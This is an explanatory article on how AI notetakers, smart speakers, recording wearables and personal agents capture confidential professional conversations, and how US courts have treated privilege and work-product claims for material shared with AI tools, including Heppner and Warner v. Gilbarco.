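# AI Listeners and the Confidentiality of Professional Conversations

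## What is an AI listener, and what protects a professional conversation?

An AI listener is an AI product that captures conversation or screen content continuously or by default. Many people now use one at work or at home, and some of what these products capture is talk that the law treats as private, such as conversations between a client and a lawyer or a patient and a doctor or therapist. The rules protecting these conversations were developed for people, paper and telephones. US courts have only started to work out how those rules apply when a company's software copies the conversation.

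Suppose the owner of a small roofing company meets her lawyer on a video call because a former foreman claims she owes him overtime and has threatened to sue. During the call, she admits that she shortened his timesheets. Months earlier, she installed an AI notetaker on her laptop to keep track of sales calls, and she has forgotten that it starts automatically. It doesn't appear in the list of participants, so her lawyer doesn't know it is running. When the call ends, the notetaker's provider has the audio, a transcript and a summary of her admission.

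Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer in Atlanta, says in ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) that he discusses nothing of substance while a notetaker is running. He can follow that rule only if he knows the notetaker is there. Thorin Klosowski, a privacy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in the same article that some meeting software does not make a notetaker's presence clear.

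### The five kinds of AI listener

The roofer's software is an **AI notetaker**, which records, transcribes and summarises meetings. Some notetakers join a call as a visible participant, while others, like hers, run silently on one person's device. An **AI scribe** records a clinic visit and drafts the medical note for the clinician to correct and sign.

A **smart speaker**, such as an Amazon Echo, sits in a room with its microphone on and responds to a wake word. A **recording wearable** is a pendant, pin or pair of glasses that captures the wearer's day, including the words of people the wearer meets. A **personal agent** is software that reads its user's email, files or screen to carry out tasks for the user. It may copy a letter from a lawyer even if it never records sound.

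A company, called the provider, operates each of these products and usually holds the recordings. Most of the difficulty with AI listeners comes from this extra party. Lawyers have dictated into tape recorders for decades without much legal trouble, but they kept the tapes themselves.

### Five protections under one name

At least five bodies of law protect the confidentiality of a conversation with a lawyer. They restrain different people and fail in different ways.

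The **duty of confidentiality** binds the professional. For lawyers, it appears in each state's version of Rule 1.6 of the professional conduct rules. Under North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016), a lawyer may not reveal information relating to a client's case unless the client consents, the work implies permission, or an exception applies. The duty covers everything the lawyer learns about the matter, from any source, and continues after the client leaves. The exceptions let a lawyer disclose information to prevent certain frauds, answer a client's accusations or obey a court order. North Dakota also requires lawyers to disclose information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, while the American Bar Association's model rule only permits it. A client who believes a lawyer has disclosed confidential information can complain to the licensing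 authority, but a leak alone does not prove a breach because the rule requires only reasonable efforts to prevent leaks. Doctors, therapists and accountants owe comparable duties under the rules of their own professions.

**Privilege** is a rule of evidence that restrains courts and opponents. It lets a client refuse to disclose certain communications in a legal proceeding and stop the lawyer from disclosing them. In *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) stated the usual test. The communication must be between client and attorney, its purpose must be legal advice, and both must intend to keep it confidential and actually do so. The privilege belongs to the client. EPIC's *Privileges*, an archived guide from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, explains that only the client can waive it and that it continues after the client's death. When the client is a company,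 the privilege belongs to the company, not to the employee who spoke with the lawyer.

The loss of privilege is called waiver, and it usually results from voluntary disclosure to someone outside the protected relationship. Congress softened the rule for accidents in 2008. Under Rule 502 in the U.S. Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence, Article V. Privileges* (2023), an inadvertent disclosure does not waive the privilege if its holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to fix it. But this protection applies only to disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, so it would not cover a forgotten notetaker that uploads a client call to a start-up's servers. The roofer's lawyer would have to rely on older case law about accidental disclosure, on which courts disagreed sharply before 2008. A few courts found waiver only when the disclosure was intentional, most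 asked whether the client had been careless and slow to react, and a few found waiver after any accidental disclosure.

**Work product** is material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation. The Supreme Court created the protection in *Hickman v. Taylor* in 1947, reasoning that lawyers would stop writing things down if they expected opponents to read their notes. Either the lawyer or the client can invoke it against an opponent. It is harder to lose by accident than privilege, because disclosure normally ends it only when the material goes to an adversary or is shared in a way likely to reach one. It is weaker than privilege in that an opponent can obtain ordinary work product by showing substantial need and an inability to get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. A lawyer's opinions and theories receive much stronger protection. Judges disagree about whether the protection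 covers material that a client prepares alone. The federal civil rule covers documents prepared "by or for" a party, but Rakoff limited the protection to work done by lawyers or at their request.

**Laws against interception** apply to private citizens as well as police. The federal Wiretap Act and similar state laws forbid secretly capturing conversations, and anyone recorded unlawfully can sue. Consent defeats the claim. Federal law and most states require only one participant's consent, while states such as California require everyone's.

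The **Fourth Amendment** binds only the government, so it offers no protection against the foreman and his lawyer, who are private citizens. It generally requires police to get a warrant before searching a place where a person reasonably expects privacy, and a defendant whose own privacy the police invaded can ask a court to exclude what they found. A person gives up this protection by consenting to a search and, under the third-party doctrine, may also lose it for information they voluntarily gave to someone else.

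### How one protection survives while another fails

The roofer's lawyer told nobody about the timesheets, and he could not see his client's notetaker. He has kept his duty of confidentiality unless a disciplinary board thinks that a careful lawyer would have asked about recording at the start of the call.

The privilege is in more danger. If the foreman sues and his lawyer demands the transcript, the dispute will be over whether the roofer kept the conversation confidential, since she was clearly seeking legal advice from her attorney. The foreman's lawyer would cite Rakoff, who wrote that even if a defendant had typed privileged information into the chatbot Claude, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and its maker, Anthropic, just as if he had told any other third party. The roofer has a decent reply, because she never chose to tell the notetaker's provider anything and can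 argue that it handled her call much as a telephone company does. Whether a judge accepts that may depend on what the provider's terms allow it to do with the recording. She could lose the privilege even though her lawyer did nothing wrong.

If the notetaker belongs to the lawyer instead, and he runs it on a free consumer account without telling his client, he may have breached his duty, because he gave her information to an outside company without her consent and perhaps without checking the terms. Her privilege has a better chance of surviving, since it was hers to waive and she did not waive it. She could still lose it, because courts sometimes hold a lawyer's carelessness against the client.

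Under the interception laws, the result depends on the state. The roofer took part in the call and set up the recording, so her lawyer probably has no complaint against her in a one-party-consent state, but he might in an all-party-consent state.

*Heppner* shows the same separation in a real criminal case. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to draft reports on his possible defence. FBI agents seized about thirty-one of these documents from his home under a search warrant. His lawyers did not challenge the warrant, so the Fourth Amendment did not help him. They claimed privilege and work product instead, and Rakoff rejected both claims because of what Heppner had done on his own initiative, not because of any leak by his lawyers.

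In all of these versions, the privilege does not cover the facts themselves. The foreman's lawyer can ask the roofer under oath whether she shortened the timesheets, and she has to answer, but he cannot ask what she told her lawyer about them.

### Why privilege exists, and why courts keep it narrow

The distinction between facts and communications comes from the leading American case on the purpose of privilege, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976 accountants auditing a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, found that the subsidiary had paid foreign officials to secure government business. Upjohn's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, sent a questionnaire to the company's foreign managers, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and about 33 other employees. Upjohn reported the payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Internal Revenue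 Service then demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes. A court of appeals held that the privilege covered only the "control group", the senior people who would decide what to do with the legal advice.

The Supreme Court reversed. A lawyer needs the facts before giving advice, and in a company those facts are often known by employees well below top management. The Court reasoned that if these employees' answers have no protection, they will hold back and the advice will suffer. The government objected that fear of liability already gives companies enough reason to consult lawyers. The Court replied that companies' investigations would still be less thorough without the privilege. It added that the same objection would apply to an individual in legal trouble, who also has every reason to talk to a lawyer, yet the common law protects that conversation.

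This candour rationale is a claim about how people behave, and the justices offered no measurements to support it. They also thought that candour depends on predictability, because people will not rely on a protection if they cannot tell what it covers. An uncertain privilege, they wrote, is "little better than no privilege at all." Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result but complained that his colleagues had praised certainty while declining to set a general rule. Anyone who is unsure today whether a notetaker has voided a meeting's privilege faces the uncertainty that worried the justices.

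The courts' need for evidence weighs against confidentiality. American judges start from the maxim that the public has a right to "every man's evidence", which the Supreme Court repeated even as it created a new privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Every privilege keeps relevant evidence from a judge or jury, and Rakoff gave this as the reason courts construe the attorney-client privilege narrowly. The court of appeals in *Upjohn* had feared that privilege would create a "zone of silence" over corporate affairs.

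The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the privilege leaves an opponent no worse off than if the client had never spoken to the lawyer. The tax authorities had a list of the employees who had talked to Thomas, could question any of them, and had already interviewed about 25. A related argument is that without a privilege people would never make the damaging statements, so a court gains little by refusing to protect them.

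That last argument is weaker when the client has forgotten that a notetaker is running. The roofer spoke freely because she had forgotten the device, so the evidence exists in a word-for-word, time-stamped transcript. A judge who admits the transcript gains useful evidence in this case. But the ruling harms later clients who hear about it and say less to their own lawyers, and they are not in the courtroom to object.

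*Upjohn* also bears on AI transcripts because of how the Court treated the lawyers' interview notes. Thomas testified that his notes recorded which answers he thought important and how he thought they fitted together. Forcing him to hand them over would have exposed his reasoning, so the Court held that the ordinary showing of need was not enough. It cited an earlier Pennsylvania decision that gave such notes absolute protection because they contain so much of the lawyer's thinking and are such poor evidence of the witness's actual words. A machine transcript, by contrast, contains all of the witness's words and, apart from the questions, almost none of the lawyer's thinking. If a lawyer uses an AI notetaker in a witness interview instead of taking notes by hand, an opponent will probably find it easier to obtain the record.

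### Which professions have a privilege

Lawyers are the simplest case. For other professions, whether a conversation is privileged can depend on the court, because American law has no single list of privileges. In 1972 the Supreme Court sent Congress a draft that listed nine. Congress dropped the list and, in Rule 501, left federal judges to develop privileges case by case. In civil cases where state law governs the claim, federal courts apply the state's privileges instead.

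*The Medical Privilege in the Federal Courts* (Broun, 2004) found no general physician-patient privilege under federal law, although more than forty states had one. The Supreme Court distinguished physicians from therapists, reasoning that a doctor can often treat a physical ailment from an examination and test results, whereas therapy depends on what the patient is willing to confide. Broun thought the distinction unjustified and argued for extending the privilege to physical medicine.

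Every state has a statute protecting confidential conversations with clergy, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The encyclopedia also describes *Mockaitis v. Harcleroad* (1997), an early case about recording a privileged conversation. An Oregon district attorney had secretly taped a jail inmate's confession to a priest, and a federal appeals court largely upheld the confession's confidentiality.

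Tax advisers have the narrowest protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality privileges relating to taxpayer communications*, tax advice from an authorised practitioner gets the same protection as a lawyer's, but only in noncriminal matters before the Internal Revenue Service and in noncriminal federal court cases brought by or against the United States. The Journal of Accountancy's *Client communications protected by Sec. 7525* (2018) notes that the protection generally doesn't cover communications about tax shelters.

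| Profession | Privilege under federal law | Privilege under state law |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Yes | Yes, in every state |
| Psychotherapists | Yes, including licensed social workers who provide therapy | Yes, in some form in all 50 states and the District of Columbia |
| Physicians | No general privilege | Yes, in more than forty states (Broun's 2004 count) |
| Clergy | Generally yes; the Supreme Court has cited it in two cases | Yes, in every state |
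| Tax advisers | Limited to noncriminal tax matters | Some states protect accountants' clients, among them Colorado and Nevada |

A "no" in the table does not affect the duty of confidentiality. A physician who gossips about a patient breaches that duty whether or not any court recognises a privilege. But in a case under federal law, a patient whose visit an AI scribe recorded may find that the conversation was never privileged. Even in states that recognise the privilege, EPIC notes, patients automatically give it up when they put their own medical condition in issue, for instance by suing over an injury.

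## What do AI listeners record, and where does it go?

The roofer's admission about the timesheets could leave her laptop within seconds. A typical notetaker sends a call's audio to its provider, whose software transcribes it, labels the speakers and writes a summary. The provider then sends the notes to a distribution list, stores a copy and sometimes trains its AI models on the transcript. Outside companies often do part of this work.

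### How a recording starts

A smart speaker is supposed to upload sound only after it detects its wake word, such as "Alexa". For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) gained full access to the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo. A small program on the device produced a confidence score, from 0 to 1, that the wake word had been spoken. The Echo lit up and began sending audio to Amazon when the score was above 0.57, or above 0.43 if it was playing music or in a call. A more powerful program on Amazon's servers then rechecked the audio and stopped the upload if it found no wake word.

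By then the Echo had uploaded at least one or two seconds of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. It had that earlier sound because a speaker keeps the last moments of audio in a local buffer that it constantly overwrites. If the server also wrongly detected the wake word, the upload could last ten seconds or more.

Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* describes a similar process today, in which each recording starts a fraction of a second before the wake word and ends when Alexa determines that the interaction is over. But Follow Up Mode lets users keep talking to Alexa without repeating the wake word, and Amazon turns this mode on for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, the generative-AI version of the assistant. A light shows when the device is recording, but only someone looking at it will notice.

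Until March 2025, some Echo owners could keep their recordings off Amazon's servers altogether with a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". Amazon withdrew it and told customers that its new AI features needed the processing power of the cloud, according to Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option* (2025). The removal affected few users. The setting had worked on only three Echo models, for US users with the device set to English, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. Customers can still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but the audio is sent to the company first.

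Notetakers work without a wake word. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) describes how products such as Otter, Fireflies, Fathom and Read.ai send a bot into Zoom, Teams or Google Meet calls. The bot usually finds meetings through its owner's calendar, so it can join a call that its owner has forgotten or should no longer attend. In Ontario, a former hospital doctor's notetaker joined a clinical meeting this way. The bot does appear in the list of participants. The meeting platforms also offer their own transcription, which some users leave on by default.

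Other notetakers take the audio directly from the user's device. Granola's *Security, privacy, and how it all works* explains that the app uses the computer's microphone and the sound of the meeting, without adding a bot to the call. The user has to start it each time, so the roofer must have had a different product. JotMe, a similar app, doesn't appear in the participant list or need the host's approval, according to its *Privacy and your data*.

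With these apps, the other people on the call depend on the user or the provider to tell them that the app is listening. Chris Pedregal, who runs Granola, told Platformer that his company chose this design because meeting software makes it hard for outside bots to join. Granola can now put an animated watermark on the user's video as a notice, but nobody sees it when the camera is off or the meeting is in person. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a plaintiff suing Granola quotes an older sales pitch from the company's website, that other people in the room "won't know it's there".

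Wearable recorders don't even need meeting software. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) warns employers about staff who record covertly with smart glasses or with devices shaped like tie clips and credit cards. A lawyer can look for a bot on a video call, but is unlikely to check a client for a wearable recorder.

Recall, a screen-capture feature that Microsoft released for Windows in 2025, saves an image of the screen every few seconds so that the user can search past activity. At release, it was off by default and stored the images on the user's computer. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse work through the accounts a user connects. If the roofer connects her email, an agent may be able to read years of messages from her lawyer, most of which he sent before the agent existed.

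### How often do speakers wake by mistake?

The best-known measurements come from *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020). The researchers played 134 hours of Netflix shows to seven smart speakers in Boston and repeated the experiment in London. They detected activations by filming the speakers' lights and monitoring their network traffic, and discarded every case in which a character had spoken the wake word. The speakers that woke most often averaged 0.40 activations an hour across all the shows. The highest rate for a single show was 0.95 an hour, from a Google Home Mini during the political drama *The West Wing*. Nearly every activation sent audio to the cloud. Most activations were short, but a tenth of those on Apple's HomePod lasted at least ten seconds.

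The researchers found no evidence that the speakers recorded constantly, but ordinary phrases could activate them. "I messed up" and "I care about" activated devices listening for "Alexa", and "I'm sorry" activated the HomePod. Therapists hear all three phrases regularly. Avoiding such phrases wouldn't help much, because most activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repeat runs.

Schönherr and colleagues tested eleven smart speakers in a soundproof room, with light sensors taped over their indicators to detect activations. Over thirteen day-long samples of American television, news and recorded speech, they found about 100 accidental triggers for "Alexa", almost 200 for Microsoft's "Cortana" and fewer than ten for "Hey Siri". The "Alexa" rate, roughly one every three hours, is close to the rates that Dubois and colleagues found. Microsoft's server checks rejected all but eight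 of the Cortana triggers, but about half of the triggers for other wake words passed their server checks.

If a smart speaker in a therapist's office woke 0.40 times an hour, it would wake about twice during five one-hour sessions. But that rate comes from playing television dialogue in a laboratory, which is a rough substitute for therapy, and manufacturers have replaced the hardware and software since 2020.

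More recent work shows that the problem persists but doesn't give a new hourly rate. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), a paper by three Samsung researchers, explains why it is hard to fix. When television dialogue triggers a smart speaker by sounding like its wake word, the resulting transcript can look like a valid request. The researchers tested filters on 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, 1,309 of which human annotators had marked as unintentional. This was a test set, so the proportion doesn't show how often real devices misfire.

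At one setting, a filter built on a language model caught 25 per cent of the unintentional activations. A version that also learned from users' reactions, such as saying "stop", caught 41 per cent. At a more aggressive setting, the basic filter caught 55 per cent but rejected about a fifth of the genuine requests made in difficult conditions, such as background noise. All of these filters run after transcription, so they can stop the assistant from answering but not from capturing the speech.

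Replacing the wake word with a button doesn't eliminate accidents either. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. The microphone opens when the wearer touches the screen or the assistant asks a question. Over six months and more than 500 users, the assistant failed to understand 6 to 7 per cent of requests. After removing duplicates, the researchers labelled the remaining 3,030 failed utterances by hand. About 71 per cent were unintended, and many of these were fragments of background speech. This suggests that around one activation in twenty was an accident, and the real figure may be higher because the researchers labelled only failed requests.

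Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* calls accidental activations "false wakes" and tells customers that they can find and delete the recordings in the Alexa app. A visitor whose voice was recorded cannot do this. In January 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle claims that its Assistant had recorded private conversations by mistake and that users then received targeted advertising, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denied wrongdoing. Apple had reached a similar settlement for $95 million in December 2024.

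### Who handles the words after the upload

Once the audio leaves the device, companies other than the provider often receive it too. Granola names Deepgram and Assembly among the firms that transcribe its customers' meetings, and OpenAI and Anthropic among those whose models write the summaries. It stores the results on Amazon's servers. A single conversation may therefore pass through four companies that the person at the other end of the call did not choose.

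Contracts limit what these vendors can do. Fireflies.ai's *Updates to Our Privacy Policy, Terms of Service & Data Processing Addendum* (2026) says that the company's vendors keep no audio, transcripts or summaries after processing and may not train models on them. Granola also forbids outside companies from training on its customers' personal data. Outsiders can't easily verify these promises, but they are more specific than most software terms were a few years ago.

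The software also has to work out who said what. Fireflies says that some of its service providers briefly process voice characteristics to tell speakers apart, that nobody uses this data to identify them, and that Fireflies doesn't store it on its own servers. For a lawyer, the speaker labels matter as much as the words. Without them, a transcript of the roofer's call wouldn't show which of the two speakers made the admission. With them, it attributes the admission to her. If the software confuses the speakers, it may also attribute her lawyer's hypothetical question to her.

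### Waninger v. Marathon Engineering

Many notetakers email their notes to participants as soon as a meeting ends. Lindsay Waninger, an environmental scientist, has sued her former employer, Marathon Engineering & Environmental Services, in New Jersey over one of these emails. The account below comes from her complaint, and no court has decided whether its allegations are true.

Waninger started work in November 2024. On 3 February 2025, three company representatives dismissed her on a video call, saying it was not "working out". An administrator had switched on Fireflies to record the meeting and take notes, according to The Employer Handbook's *That Time an AI Note-Taker Turned a Termination Call*. After Waninger left, the others stayed on the call and Fireflies kept transcribing. One of them described the ideal replacement as "[h]opefully a relatively strapping young man". Fireflies then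 emailed Waninger a link to the transcript, which included this conversation. She sued for sex discrimination on 12 August 2026.

Parker Poe's *Your AI Notetaker Is Still Listening* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, observes that the notetaker did what someone had configured it to do. If the complaint is accurate, no one hacked it and it did not malfunction. The company's representatives adjusted what they said when Waninger left, but the list of people who would receive the transcript stayed the same. Gizmodo's *Otter AI Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent* reports that an AI researcher described a similar experience with Otter. After a Zoom call with investors, he received a transcript that included confidential details they had discussed after he left.

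Lawyers often hold meetings like this. Suppose the roofer and her lawyer negotiate with the foreman's lawyer on a video call. After he hangs up, she and her lawyer stay on to discuss the most she would pay. A notetaker with the same settings would send him that figure.

Sharing links can widen the audience further. Roth (2026), in *PSA*, reported that Granola called its notes private by default but let anyone with the link view them. A participant who forwards such a link or pastes it into a shared document gives others access to the notes.

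### Storage, human review and training

Providers differ in what they keep. Granola's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 8 September, says the company discards the audio once it has a transcript. But it keeps notes and transcripts indefinitely unless the user deletes them, and only Enterprise customers can arrange a different period, according to the current version of *Security, privacy, and how it all works*. Discarding the audio protects the speakers' voices and saves storage, but it also prevents anyone from checking the transcript against the recording. Pedregal told Platformer that Granola was looking into automatically deleting verbatim transcripts and keeping only a condensed record.

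Under its *Data retention policy*, Otter keeps personal information for as long as its purposes or the law require. The policy gives no number of days. Alexa customers can have their recordings deleted after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to save them at all. Even if they save no recordings, Amazon keeps the text transcripts for 30 days after the last interaction in a conversation unless the customer deletes them sooner. *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) cites earlier research in which most users preferred retention periods shorter than the defaults, and many smart-speaker owners were surprised that companies had saved their voice recordings permanently.

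The meeting platform may hold a separate record. Koestel (2026), in *AI meeting transcripts pose new litigation discovery risks*, warns that Zoom can save chat messages to the host's computer or cloud account, including private messages between participants. Microsoft Teams keeps meeting chats by default, subject to the organisation's retention rules. If a lawyer messages a client in the meeting chat during a negotiation hosted on the other side's Zoom account, the other side may receive a copy.

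Some recordings also reach human listeners. In 2019, news that smart-speaker companies had employees transcribing customers' recordings caused an outcry, and several companies paused the practice. Amazon says people still review "an extremely small sample" of Alexa interactions to improve its models. Otter asks users to tick a box, which the other participants don't see, before its staff review a recording. It makes users responsible for getting the other participants' permission, as eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* reports.

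Consumer and business plans differ most in how customers' data may be used for training. Otter uses a tick-box to ask users for permission to train on their transcripts, according to Michigan Public (2025). Sembly AI's *How can I opt out my meeting data* says the company trains on some anonymised meetings unless the customer objects. AI companies often have similar rules for their general assistants. Mistral's *Do you use my voice messages to train your models* distinguishes between consumer and business subscriptions, and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says it may train on content from services for individuals, including ChatGPT and its earlier agent Operator, unless they opt out. When Martisiute (2026) looked for the opt-out setting for *How to Opt Out of Zoom AI Training*, she found that Zoom says it doesn't train its models on any meeting content.

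| Provider | Training on content from individual or standard plans | Training on content from Enterprise plans |
|---|---|---|
| Granola | Yes, after removing identifying details, unless the user opts out | No, unless the customer opts in |
| Sembly AI | Yes, on some anonymised meetings, unless the customer opts out | No |
| Mistral (voice messages) | Possible, unless the user opts out | No, unless the customer opts in |
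| Fireflies | No | No |
| JotMe | No | No |

A large law firm with an Enterprise contract gets the protective setting automatically, while a solo lawyer or a client on an ordinary plan often has to find it. Similarly, in health care, only Enterprise customers can get Granola to sign the business associate contract that HIPAA requires. That contract covers Granola's desktop and laptop apps but not its mobile and wearable ones. Granola also warns these customers to keep patients' details out of meeting titles and calendar invitations, because it doesn't remove them from those fields.

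Removing names may not make a conversation anonymous. In a small town, a story about a roofing company owner who shortened her foreman's timesheets could identify her without naming anyone. The plaintiff in a lawsuit against Otter argues more broadly that even sophisticated methods of removing identifying details are unreliable.

### What deletion leaves behind

Suppose the roofer finds the transcript and wants it deleted. Fireflies and Granola both say they delete a customer's data within 30 days of the customer closing the account, but this doesn't remove copies already downloaded or pasted into an email. Granola also makes encrypted backups every day.

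Deleting a conversation doesn't remove its data from a model already trained on it. Granola says that it can't isolate or extract a particular customer's data from a trained model, and that removing the data may require retraining the whole model. Amazon reserves the right to keep using systems it trained on data that a customer has since deleted. Deleting an Alexa recording also leaves other records, such as what Alexa did in response to a request and any information that an outside developer's Alexa app has stored.

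The roofer may not be free to delete the transcript anyway. Koestel, a commercial litigator in New Jersey, writes that a company must preserve its meeting transcripts once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. The roofer's former foreman has already threatened one. Many platforms automatically delete recordings and transcripts after 30 to 90 days. If hers does, she may have to turn that setting off to preserve the transcript, which contains her admission.

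## How have courts ruled on confidential material given to an AI?

On 10 February 2026, two federal courts ruled on whether people preparing for a court case could withhold their chatbot exchanges from their opponents. In New York, Judge Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the fraud defendant Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude. In Detroit, a magistrate judge refused to make a woman suing for employment discrimination turn over her exchanges with ChatGPT. At least four other courts ruled on similar disputes before December.

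In each of these cases, someone chose to use a chatbot, whereas the roofer had forgotten that her notetaker was running. But the rulings are among the first in America on whether confidential material stays legally protected once it reaches an AI company, and lawyers on both sides of her case would cite them.

### United States v. Heppner

Heppner used Claude in 2025, after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation. He already had lawyers, but they hadn't suggested that he use Claude. After the FBI seized his reports, prosecutors agreed not to read them until the court ruled.

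Heppner's lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had typed in information he learned from the lawyers, had written the reports in order to talk to them, and had later shared the contents with them. Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of the three parts of the privilege test, and perhaps all three.

The test requires a communication between a client and an attorney. Claude is not an attorney, and Rakoff wrote that this alone was enough to defeat the claim. Some commentators had compared typing into Claude to typing into an online word processor. He replied that using a word processor isn't privileged in itself, and that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", which a user cannot have with Claude.

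The communication must also be confidential. Rakoff relied on Anthropic's February 2025 privacy policy, in which the company told users that it collected what they typed and what Claude produced, used this data for training, and could disclose it to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". Anthropic could make some of these disclosures in connection with a dispute even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. A client's private notes for a meeting with a lawyer can be privileged, but Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party.

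Rakoff thought the remaining requirement, that the purpose be legal advice, was perhaps a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel", but they conceded that they had not told him to. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. He noted that when prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it responded that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. Heppner later gave the documents to his lawyers, but an unprivileged document does not become privileged when a lawyer receives it.

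He added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a professional working as the lawyer's agent. Courts have accepted accountants in that role since the *Kovel* decision of 1961. Many lawyers will want to rely on this remark, but it was not part of the ruling, and Rakoff did not explain how a lawyer's instruction would fix the problem he had found in the privacy policy.

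Rakoff's remark about waiver, which the foreman's lawyer would cite against the roofer, is in the opinion's third footnote. Rakoff was responding to a suggestion by Heppner's lawyers at the hearing that the documents contained information they had given their client. Another judge could reasonably give the remark little weight, because the lawyers raised the point only in passing and Rakoff explained his conclusion in only two sentences.

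Rakoff held separately that the work-product doctrine did not protect the documents, even assuming Heppner had prepared them in anticipation of litigation, because his lawyers had not asked for them. The lawyers also conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it when Heppner wrote them. Since Rakoff found that the protection had never applied, he didn't have to decide whether using Claude would have waived it.

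Heppner's lawyers also cited a federal criminal rule that exempts a defendant's own reports from the material he must give prosecutors before trial. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply because the FBI had taken the documents under a warrant. Heppner would have had a better argument if prosecutors had asked for them through the ordinary exchange of evidence.

A jury convicted Heppner on 7 May 2026 of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and making false statements to auditors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (2025, since updated). In September the court moved his sentencing to 21 October.

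### Warner v. Gilbarco and Morgan v. V2X

The Detroit plaintiff, Sohyon Warner, represented herself because her lawyers had withdrawn. The companies she was suing demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. District Judge Gershwin Drain referred the dispute to Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026), who decided it in *Warner v. Gilbarco*.

Patti refused the companies' motion first because it was late. They had filed it on 23 December 2025, eighteen days after the deadline for gathering evidence. He then explained why he would have refused it even if it had been on time. He held that the federal civil rule on work product covered Warner's material because she was a party preparing her own case. Using ChatGPT had not waived that protection, because it did not amount to disclosure to an adversary. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not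 persons", and he adopted Warner's argument that the companies' theory would destroy work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment. *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (McGuireWoods, 2026) points out that he did not address attorney-client privilege.

Warner had also asked for two reports from the companies' internal investigations, and in the same order Patti refused her too, citing *Upjohn*. He first questioned the companies' lawyer until he was satisfied that no witness's statement had been recorded or transcribed word for word. If the investigators had run an AI notetaker during the interviews, the lawyer could not have given that assurance.

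In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), a magistrate judge in Colorado, agreed with Patti and explained the point more fully. Archie Morgan, a former V2X manager, was also representing himself in a discrimination case. Dominguez Braswell traced the civil rule's wording to 1970, when its drafters extended it beyond lawyers' work to material prepared "by or for" a party. She reasoned that someone without a lawyer has to be both party and advocate, and that AI may make doing both manageable for the first time. Limiting the protection to people with lawyers would put everyone else at a further disadvantage.

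She accepted that chatbot companies collect their users' data, but wrote that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems and that people with Gmail accounts have not given up all confidentiality. She thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger with chatbots than with email, because their makers design them to draw people into candid conversation. She borrowed this reasoning from cases about email and phone-location records under the Fourth Amendment, which she acknowledged is a separate body of law.

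### The rulings that followed

Warner and Morgan had no lawyers, so their cases left open how a court would treat a business that did. On 3 June 2026 Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court answered that question in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. Tate had withheld a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations about the dispute, and Dorfman read them privately before ruling, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). He held that such conversations can be work product under the Texas rule, which also covers material prepared "by or for a party", and that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection.

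Dorfman ordered Tate to produce some pages that did not qualify for protection, according to Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant's AI Conversations*. He also required Tate to identify every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT.

A day later, in *Assini v. Hayward*, Justice Rhonda Fischer of a New York trial court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for everything in a self-represented defendant's ChatGPT account. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first such ruling on a demand sent to the AI company instead of the litigant. The defendant had compared his chats to notes on a legal pad, and Fischer agreed that work-product protection covered them.

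In *Fontainebleau Florida Hotel v. Boteach*, decided on 21 October 2026, a federal court in Florida refused to let a defendant withhold all its communications with AI platforms, according to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026). The court accepted that such documents can be work product even if no lawyer asked for them, but the defendant must show that it created each one to prepare for litigation.

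| Case | Who used the AI | Protection claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* (federal, New York) | Criminal defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | Privilege and work product | Neither applied |
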